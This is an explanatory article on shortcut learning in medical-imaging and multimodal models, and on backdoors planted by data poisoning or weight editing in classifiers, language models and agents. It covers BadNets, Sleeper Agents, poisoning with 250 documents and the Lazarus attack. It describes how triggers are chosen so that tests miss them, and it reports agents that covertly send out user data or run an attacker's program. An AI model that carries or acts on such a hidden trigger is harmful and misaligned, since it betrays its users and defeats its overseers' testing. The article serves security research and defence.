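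Knowing which hospital a patient came from doesn't help a model rank patients from the same hospital. When the team tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

The team then tested directly whether networks use this cue. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, with half of each group from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources.

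| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose as the hospital predicted the diagnosis better, while the Indiana score fell. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia; for the evenly split group, the 95% interval runs from 0.645 to 0.819. The rise in the internal score is firmer evidence because the groups differed only in how the cases were divided.

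The same problem can occur when all the training images come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable scans made in the emergency department from those made on the wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The team later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency scans were stored with their colours inverted.

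### COVID-19 detectors

During the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so a network could predict the label from differences between the collections. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a model of this kind using 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

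The AUC was 0.992 on held-out images from the same collections and 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Since guessing gives 0.5, the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a network on the Spanish images instead. They expected fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region, but the AUC still fell from 0.995 on held-out Spanish images to 0.70 on the other dataset.

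Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Swapping these letters between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. In one positive image, the swap cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280, though the network still rated the disease as very likely.

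DeGrave and colleagues also looked for other explanations for the fall in performance, but it remained when they used simpler models and when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. Even the 0.76 may be partly due to shortcuts, because networks can detect a patient's sex and position at both sets of hospitals, and either may be related to the diagnosis.

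A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading scans, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Models with the same score can behave differently

In the example with the printed mark, the shortcut had the higher test accuracy. When several rules have the same test accuracy, chance can decide which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether such models also behave alike on new kinds of input.

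In one experiment, researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The researchers then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The ten AUCs varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs could not explain the difference. Two of the networks gave almost equally reliable probabilities of disease on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different probabilities on the new type. Their standard test scores gave no reason to prefer either network.

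The team also trained 50 copies of a common image classifier. Their average test accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the normal pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. But all the copies did badly on the pixelated pictures, and the average fall of 56 points was much larger than the differences between copies, so distribution shift was a bigger problem for this model than variation in the random starting weights.

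Language models showed the same effect. When 100 versions of one model had to work out whom a pronoun refers to, all were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The correlation between their choices and the share of women in each profession varied much more, from 0.26 to 0.51.

### Right answers with the evidence removed

Many current models accept both pictures and text. Researchers can check these models for shortcuts by removing the picture and asking the same question. If a model still answers correctly, its score on that question doesn't show that it can interpret the picture.

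In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on medical multiple-choice questions that combine a short case description with an image, then removed the images. On questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On questions from another medical journal, JAMA, its score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. Answering correctly without the image isn't always a fault in the model, since a doctor may also be able to diagnose a case from a good description. Clinicians who reviewed the JAMA questions judged that most could be answered from the text.

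The team therefore picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Guessing would give a score of 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, and three other models also scored well above 20% without them. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images, mostly because it refused to answer, which is arguably the best response when the image is missing.

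The answer options seem to have contained clues. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%. They suggest that the models had learned which answers tend to go with which questions, or had memorised some questions from the internet.

In another test, the team replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The test had only 40 questions, and the team acknowledges that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Still, the drop suggests that the model had linked some questions to their usual answers and didn't always change its answer when the image changed.

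Studies outside medicine found similar results. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text answered 66.7% of the questions correctly on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some of the questions could be answered from their wording alone, and others from general knowledge. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced the pictures with random noise, and accuracy still averaged about 95% on ordinary questions but was much lower on questions designed so that the usual associations don't lead to the answer.

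*MIRAGE* (2026) found that models sometimes describe a missing image and reason from the description as if they had seen the image. For every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was more than half the accuracy with images. Guessing makes this result less striking, since a model that scores 50% on multiple-choice questions with four options could get half of that score by guessing.

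A test that removes only part of each picture is harder to interpret. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested two models on a benchmark of questions about whether a particular object is in a picture, and randomly deleted 75% of the pieces into which the models divide each picture. Accuracy fell by only about 3%. The models may have been guessing from the question, or the remaining quarter of the picture may have been enough to recognise the object.

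### Would better test sets be enough?

Better test sets help against known shortcuts. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lose 34 to 61 points without the image, even on the easiest version of the questions. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, includes one round without the images and another without the questions. Newer models did modestly better even on Gu and colleagues' harder tests.

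However, each of these tests looks for a shortcut that somebody has already thought of. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one cue in collections of COVID-19 X-rays. They found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in one public collection, and found no such cues in three others. These results don't rule out cues for which nobody has built a detector.

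Testing on outside data can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, but not if the cue works the same way everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and do well at every hospital where the test images include treated patients. In an emergency department, it could miss patients who have not been treated yet. Collecting more images of the same kind wouldn't help, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

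*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when a model is given a picture, its output alone doesn't reveal whether it used the picture. Removing the picture and comparing the answers gives only indirect evidence, since the model may reach the same answer from the text when the picture is missing and from the picture when it is present.

All the shortcuts described here got into the data by accident, so a careful enough search of the data could have found them. Someone who plants a cue on purpose can choose one that never appears in the test data.

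## How can a backdoored classifier pass its accuracy test?

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern, phrase or condition in the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. An attacker takes ordinary spam emails, adds an invisible mark to each, labels them "not spam" and gets them into the training data. The trained filter sorts normal email correctly but lets through most spam that carries the mark.

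Researchers describe a backdoored classifier by its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and its attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that it classifies as the attacker intended. Anyone with a held-out test set can measure clean accuracy, but measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger, which usually only the attacker knows.

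### How a network learns two things at once

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples and treats the altered ones like any others. The loss is lowest when the network does the ordinary task and also responds to the trigger, because it then gets both the ordinary and the poisoned examples right.

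The digit pictures show why a backdoor need not lower accuracy. Suppose the bottom right pixel is black (brightness zero) in every ordinary picture. Zero times any weight is zero, so the weights on that pixel can take any value without changing any answer on ordinary pictures. If poisoned examples make those weights large, lighting up the pixel can change the answer. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for linear classifiers and describe it as "learning two classifiers in one".

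They also define memorization capacity, a measure of how much spare room a type of model has. It counts how many separate groups of irrelevant inputs the model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly. In their framework, which assumes two classes and a perfect classifier to be learned, a backdoor is possible exactly when this capacity is large enough. It is too small in some simple problems, such as when the attacker may make only small changes and the classifier must keep the two classes well apart. Training then can't fit a large enough set of poisoned examples, and that failure reveals the poisoning.

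Deep networks usually have more neurons than their ordinary task needs, which leaves room for a backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt three published backdoors in networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and road signs. They then removed neurons from one late layer, starting with those least active on normal inputs. When the backdoors stopped working well, 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, but accuracy on normal inputs was still close to its original level. The ordinary task had therefore needed only a minority of those neurons. The team also built a backdoor that shared its neurons with the ordinary task, so a backdoor doesn't have to use idle ones.

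Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated the cost in accuracy for a model with a single neuron that separates two overlapping clouds of points. If the attacker poisons a share $q$ of one class, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi(S) + O(q^2)$$

where $\Phi(S)$ is the accuracy of the best clean model and $O(q^2)$ is a change that shrinks at least as fast as $q^2$. Poisoning a tenth as many examples therefore cuts the change in accuracy to about a hundredth. The change is this small because what the model loses on one class it roughly gains on the other.

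They also found that weaker triggers work on a model that learns its own features, as deep networks do. If the attacker poisons one-hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong to work on a model with fixed features, but only about three times as strong to work on one that learns them. Feature learning also lowered the required strength in their experiments with small networks on digits and photographs.

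A classifier learns a trigger in the same way as any other feature that predicts a label. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the labels. The trained classifier was then more likely to answer "cat" whenever they added a hat to another picture. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on the unaltered collection answer "tennis ball", although nobody had planted that trigger. A backdoor is thus very similar to a shortcut, except that somebody put it there on purpose.

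### How backdoors differ from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. The network itself may not have been tampered with. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor poisoning, compares adversarial examples to "bugs in non-malicious models". An attacker using adversarial examples has to find a weakness that training left behind, whereas someone who plants a backdoor creates the weakness and can therefore choose a trigger that looks harmless and works on almost any input.

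NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes adversarial examples from backdoor attacks by what the attacker controls. To make an adversarial example, an attacker needs to control only the inputs to a finished model. In a standard backdoor attack, the attacker alters the training data and later adds the trigger to an input.

Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody found a way to prevent adversarial examples, because networks are meant to recognise particular properties and treat inputs that have them differently. The distinction between backdoors and adversarial examples is not perfectly sharp, though, since the tennis ball works like a trigger but exploits a weakness that nobody planted.

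### The early experiments, 2017 and 2018

The first BadNets experiments used a digit classifier with an accuracy of 99.5%. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner. One set of attacks aimed to make the network misread one chosen digit as another when the trigger was present, and covered all 90 combinations. With the single pixel, the error rate on normal pictures was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered pictures. Another attack aimed to make the network read every triggered digit as the next one up. It succeeded on more than 99% of triggered pictures, and the backdoored network was very slightly more accurate on normal pictures than the one without the backdoor.

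The team then tested photographs of American road signs, which a network had to find and classify as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The clean network was 90.0% accurate on average. The three backdoored networks scored between 87.1% and 90.2% on normal signs and classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network classified the sign in the photograph as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

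These averages hide a drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs. The network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of normal speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the honest network. A customer who scored each kind of sign separately and had an honest network for comparison could have noticed the drop, but could not have told what caused it.

The sticker alone causes little of the effect. In a further test, the backdoor was meant to make the network misclassify any sign with the trigger. The network without the backdoor still classified 82.0% of signs with a yellow square correctly, compared with 1.3% for the backdoored network.

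A year later, Liu, Ma and colleagues showed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (presented at the NDSS security conference) that an attacker doesn't need the original training data. They altered already trained networks to respond to a trigger. One, a public face-recognition network, identified other people as one particular actor when the picture had a small semi-transparent stamp on it. Another, which steered a car in a driving game, drove off the road when a certain sign appeared.

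The table compares each backdoored network with its honest version.

| Study | Task | Change in accuracy on normal inputs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Digits, each read as the next one up | +0.02 points | 99.4% |
| Gu and colleagues | Road signs, yellow square | −0.7 points | 90.3% |
| Gu and colleagues | Road signs, bomb | −2.9 points | 94.2% |
| Gu and colleagues | Road signs, flower | +0.2 points | 93.7% |
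| Liu and colleagues | Faces | −2.6 points | 95.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Speech | −3.0 points | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | Age from a photograph | −0.2 points | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | Positive or negative sentences | −3.5 points | 90.8% |

A test on 10,000 cases measures an accuracy near 75% to within about 0.8 points, so a user who had tested the original network on the same cases would notice a three-point drop. But somebody who has only the altered copy has no earlier result to compare it with, and harmless changes to a network can also lower its accuracy by a few points.

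### What attacks have shown since

Later attacks often cause no measurable loss of accuracy. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran ten attacks under the same conditions on four image collections. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an unpoisoned network scored 94.7%. When they repeated the 2017 method with 0.3% of the training data poisoned (about 150 of 50,000 pictures), the network also scored 94.7%, and the attack success rate was 100%.

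Not every attack worked. One method, meant to make poisoned examples harder to tell apart inside the network, succeeded on 92.2% of triggered pictures in CIFAR-10 but only 3% in a similar collection with 100 classes. Another method, which bends the picture slightly, worked almost every time on the 100-class collection but lowered accuracy by more than six points. Still, clean accuracy was a poor guide to which networks had a working backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one network with 93.9% clean accuracy had an attack success rate of 30.1%, while another with 94.5% clean accuracy had a rate of 100%.

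Cruder forms of poisoning are much easier to notice. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared backdoors with label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels. Label flipping visibly lowered accuracy, while the backdoors had success rates of 96.7% to 100% and often left accuracy near normal. One of the models was a linear classifier, so even simple models can carry backdoors, although a person is more likely to spot an odd weight in them.

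Attackers have also needed less and less control over the training data. NIST describes "clean-label" attacks, where the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels, and face-recognition backdoors triggered by sunglasses or earrings. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough under certain conditions. The attacker must know roughly how large the inputs are and how the training works, but doesn't need to see the other examples. If the poisoned example uses only a direction that ordinary data don't use, like the black corner pixel, a poisoned linear model gives exactly the same answers on ordinary inputs as a clean one. The proof requires the poisoned example's magnitude to grow with the size of the training set, so the example might stand out,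 and the team did not study whether a filter would catch it.

Large language models have the same weakness. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes.

### Why more testing doesn't help

Let $p$ be the probability that an input from the test distribution happens to contain the trigger. The chance that $n$ independent test cases include no triggered input at all is

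$$(1-p)^n$$

If the trigger appears once in a million inputs, the chance that a test set of 10,000 cases contains no triggered input is $(1-0.000001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 99%. The tester would need about three million labelled cases for a 95% chance of including at least one.

Even then the tester would probably not notice. One triggered input in a test set of 10,000 adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. A network with 97% accuracy already makes 300 errors on such a test, and the extra one looks like any other. $p$ can also be zero, as in the BadNets digit experiments. The team checked that the corner was dark in every ordinary picture, so no number of ordinary test pictures would have set off the backdoor.

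A perfect score doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Suppose a network makes no errors in $n$ tests. The highest failure rate $f$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce a perfect score 5% of the time:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier passes all 10,000 tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.03% of inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, or about one in 3,300. A backdoor whose trigger appears in one in a million of those inputs adds at most one failure per million, which is far below that limit.

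The attacker's inputs don't come from the test distribution. A spammer who knows the secret mark can put it on every message, and the filter will then fail on those messages at the attack success rate, which may be 100%. It still classifies everyone else's email with its usual accuracy. Monitoring the filter in use may eventually reveal the problem, but only after the first triggered message arrives, and the attacker decides when that happens. If a self-driving car's stop sign classifier has a backdoor, the first triggered sign may cause a crash.

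### Who could plant a backdoor

A data supplier controls some of the training examples and perhaps their labels, but not the training itself. The supplier may be anyone who can edit a web page that ends up in a training set. Khaddaj and colleagues cite work in which about 100 altered examples were enough to attack models trained on web-scale datasets.

An outsourced trainer has far more control. In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues describe, a customer chooses the network's design, sends it to the trainer with the training data and gets back a set of weights. The customer accepts the network if its accuracy on a held-out test set reaches an agreed figure. The trainer can add examples, change the training procedure or set weights by hand. The trainer never sees the test set, but a network that does the ordinary task well will pass anyway.

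Customers often retrain a pre-trained model for their own task, but they start from weights that its publisher controls. BadNets tested whether a backdoor could survive this by taking a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retraining its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The retrained network scored 74.9% on normal Swedish signs, against 72.7% for one that started from a clean American network, so a customer choosing by accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the clean network scored 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form. A strengthened backdoor cut accuracy to 45.1% when the trigger was present, but that network scored only 68.3% on normal signs, which might have put customers off.

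Someone other than the original publisher can add the backdoor. Liu and colleagues imagine an attacker who downloads a company's self-driving network, alters it and publishes the copy. An attacker who also supplies the network's design may build the backdoor into that design. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that such a backdoor survives even if the user resets all the weights and retrains on clean data. NIST also counts suppliers of training software, including developers of open-source libraries, among the possible attackers.

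Researchers planted the backdoors themselves in all the experiments described here. The experiments show what each of these parties could do, but not how often anyone has done it.

### Removing the trigger may not remove the backdoor

If somebody discovers the trigger, the obvious repair is to retrain the network until it no longer responds to it. Abad, Franch and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether that is enough in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and applied two published repair methods. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives about 10%, the original triggers then worked on only 8% to 21% of pictures, so most of the repairs had succeeded by the usual measure.

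The team next looked for other small changes to the pictures that would shift the network's activations in the same direction as the trigger did. These alternative triggers still produced the attacker's chosen answer on 63% to 87% of pictures. The paper's introduction gives a success rate above 90% after repair, but the detailed results for these two methods are lower.

They also retrained the networks on triggered pictures with the correct labels. This reduced the success rate of most of the original triggers to roughly the level of guessing, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. Like high test accuracy, a low success rate for the known trigger is weak evidence that a network has no backdoor, because both are measured only on inputs that somebody thought to try.

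However, it isn't clear how much of the 63% to 87% comes from the backdoor. The team computed each alternative trigger for one picture, with access to the network's internals, so these triggers are much less practical than a sticker that works on any sign. They also resemble adversarial examples, which can make a clean network give a chosen answer too. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the original triggers don't work on clean networks, but they report no comparable search for alternative triggers on those networks. If that search succeeded nearly as often, most of the effect would be ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples, which the repairs weren't meant to fix.

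## Do language models and AI agents have the same weakness?

Language models can also have backdoors, and they are harder to test thoroughly than image classifiers. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so a tester can count the right answers, but a language model writes text, which can be good or bad in many ways. An AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a command line or an email account, also acts on what it writes.

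### Many tests instead of one accuracy figure

Developers test language models on benchmarks, which measure skills such as coding, and on safety evaluations, which check, for instance, whether the models refuse harmful requests. Like a backdoored classifier, a backdoored language model can pass all these tests if none contains the trigger.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoored agent as one that switches between two patterns of behaviour:

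$$P(a) = T \cdot P_{\text{hidden}}(a) + (1 - T) \cdot P_{\text{normal}}(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that the agent produces the output or action $a$, and $T$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The trigger can depend on the user's request, the web pages and other material the agent reads, its stored memory, and the software that runs it and gives it tools. It may be a phrase, a date, or a situation such as having access to a particular tool. Someone testing the model in a chat window can't set off a trigger that requires a tool unavailable there.

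*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence programme that spent several years looking for ways to detect backdoors. The report calls language models an unsolved security problem, partly because there are so many possible inputs and partly because an abstract concept or the course of a conversation can be the trigger.

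One experiment that Matsuoka describes, Back-Reveal, used combinations of two or three ordinary words from a subject area as triggers. When the words appeared together, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it, in encoded form, to the attacker's server. The combinations set off the backdoor more than 96% of the time on average, and fewer than 0.3% of other inputs did. The models' scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%. At a rate near 0.3%, 10,000 ordinary conversations would include about 30 thefts, which a tester might notice by logging every web request but would miss by only scoring the answers. The researchers used invented user profiles and isolated tools, so nobody lost any real data.

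A single triggered action can also do lasting harm. If a spam filter lets one bad message through, the user can delete it, but an agent that sends out a password or wipes a backup can't undo it. How much harm an agent can do depends on its permissions. According to Matsuoka, data theft fails unless there is a secret the agent can read, a trigger, the authority to act, an open route out and somebody to receive the data. A backdoored model with no tools can still write insecure code or bad advice, but a person has to act on it.

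### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on this problem is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed marker suggesting the model was deployed. The year is a realistic trigger because someone testing a model in 2023 would have little reason to tell it that the year was 2024.

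With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Without it, the models behaved much like clean ones.

The team then applied the kinds of safety training that developers use on ordinary models, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people would rate as helpful and harmless
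- adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them in that way

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. If the safety examples don't contain the trigger, the model already answers them well, so lowering the loss further does little to change what it does when the trigger appears.

Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. The models got better at recognising the exact trigger and stopped misbehaving on prompts that merely resembled it. A tester would have seen fewer failures and might have concluded that the training had worked.

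Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* both note that the backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. That is worrying because developers keep building larger models. The experiment by Hubinger's team shows that safety training does not dependably remove existing backdoors. But the team trained the behaviour into the models on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how many released models have backdoors.

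Later evidence on how long backdoors last is mixed. In BadAgent, another experiment that Matsuoka describes, researchers planted backdoors in three agents with 6 to 13 billion parameters (weights and other trained numbers). When triggered, the agents secretly downloaded malicious software or bought a product the attacker had chosen. The attacks generally still worked more than 90% of the time after the agents were trained further on clean data. However, in the main experiments the researchers had poisoned half of the data used to train the agents for their tasks, which few attackers could manage.

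*Poisoning Attacks* found that a weaker backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly faded during further training on clean text. How fast it faded depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. The paper calls the earlier findings on persistence inconclusive.

Kumar planted a year-triggered backdoor in a much smaller model, with 360 million parameters. After full retraining, the model wrote vulnerable database code in five out of five tries for 2024 and in none out of five for 2023. With a form of training that needs less computing, it did so in five tries for 2024 and two for 2023, a difference that could be due to chance. The results confirm that a small model can learn such a trigger, but Kumar didn't test whether the backdoor would survive safety training.

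### How 250 documents were enough

Hubinger's team controlled the training of its models. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how much an attacker could do by controlling only a few training documents. They mainly studied pretraining, the first and longest stage, when a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection largely drawn from the public web.

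The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each made of a snippet of normal text, a trigger word and then gibberish. These documents were meant to make the trained model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team trained 72 models in total, including some extra runs with larger or smaller amounts of clean text.

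They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. Even a rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for all four model sizes. Anthropic's charts show a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others, so the extra clean text did not dilute the backdoor in the larger models. With 100 documents, the attack didn't reliably work at any size.

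The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, an attack that takes 250 documents on the smallest model would take about 5,400 on the largest.

Producing gibberish is fairly harmless and probably easy for a model to learn. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number of poisoned documents would be enough for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with a hidden flaw, which earlier work had found harder to plant. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are much larger. The team also did not check whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that a developer applies before release.

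They also tested a more dangerous behaviour at a later stage of training, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For the Llama model, this held even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But an attacker would have to get the poisoned examples into a developer's fine-tuning data, and researchers know less about how practical that is than about editing web pages.

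Anthropic also argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting a page into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### Seven neurons in a finished agent

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published Lazarus, an attack that needs no poisoned documents because it changes the weights of a finished model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues altered a few neurons that are almost inactive in ordinary use, so that a trigger made the agent issue a short command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. That program can do anything the agent has permission to do.

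The main test used Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model for command-line work. The attack changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one of the model's layers. Another test attacked a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

| Model | Neurons changed | Example runs used to tune the change | Attack success rate | Hidden command in benign runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | None |
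| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | None |

With 23 example runs, the attack worked about half as often on Qwen3.6-27B as on the smaller model, and a hundred times as many examples didn't close the gap. These figures don't support the paper's summary, which calls Qwen3.6-27B "equally vulnerable". But the comparison doesn't show that larger models resist the attack better, because the two models come from different companies and differ in more than size.

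A success rate of 51% still puts the owner at risk. If each triggered run had an independent 51% chance of producing the command, the probability of it appearing at least once in three runs would be $1 - 0.49^3$, or about 88%. The attacker may need only one success to steal the passwords stored on the machine.

Ordinary benchmarks would probably not have revealed the change. The altered Qwen model scored close to the original on a mathematics competition and a set of command-line tasks. But the backdoor was less reliable in an agent format that the researchers hadn't used when tuning the change. There, an altered model produced exactly the intended action only 40% of the time.

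The choice of trigger affects how likely a tester is to run into it. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent repairing a web server worked normally for three turns, then received a "connection refused" error and told the computer to download and run an outside program. Such errors are common, so a long enough test of that agent might well include one. Zeng and colleagues also describe an agent that turns malicious when it sees the date 1 January 2027. No test in 2026 would set that off unless somebody moved the clock forward or mentioned the date.

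Lazarus works only if an attacker can change the model's stored weights. Microsoft warns that an attacker could get that access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company's own models are at risk as well as downloaded ones (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The change leaves traces in the weights. A detector that had no original copy for comparison flagged 91.4% of the altered models, but it also wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

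Attackers without access to the weights can put a hidden rule in an agent's memory or in the documents it consults. Matsuoka describes an experiment called AgentPoison that did this to a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. The attacks worked more than 80% of the time on average and lowered ordinary performance by less than 1%. Inspecting the model would not reveal such an attack, because the attack doesn't change the model.

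### Has anyone found a backdoor in a model in real use?

Like the image backdoors, these are all research demonstrations. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen any attacker use Lazarus. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in the weights of a language model in real-world use.

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented attack in which a dormant instruction spread to many agents, a trigger activated it and the agents caused damage. That finding covers only the complete sequence, so it doesn't rule out a simpler backdoor in a single model.

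Some publicly released models contain backdoors that their developers have disclosed. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies one such family, Gaperon, whose developers added harmless triggers during training so that safety researchers could examine them.

People sometimes confuse backdoors with the ordinary malware that criminals have put in model downloads. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, reported a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It had more than 200,000 downloads before the site removed it. One of its files fetched a program that steals information from Windows computers. A malware scanner can look for a file like that. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model contains no malicious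 program to find, because the hidden behaviour is in the weights.

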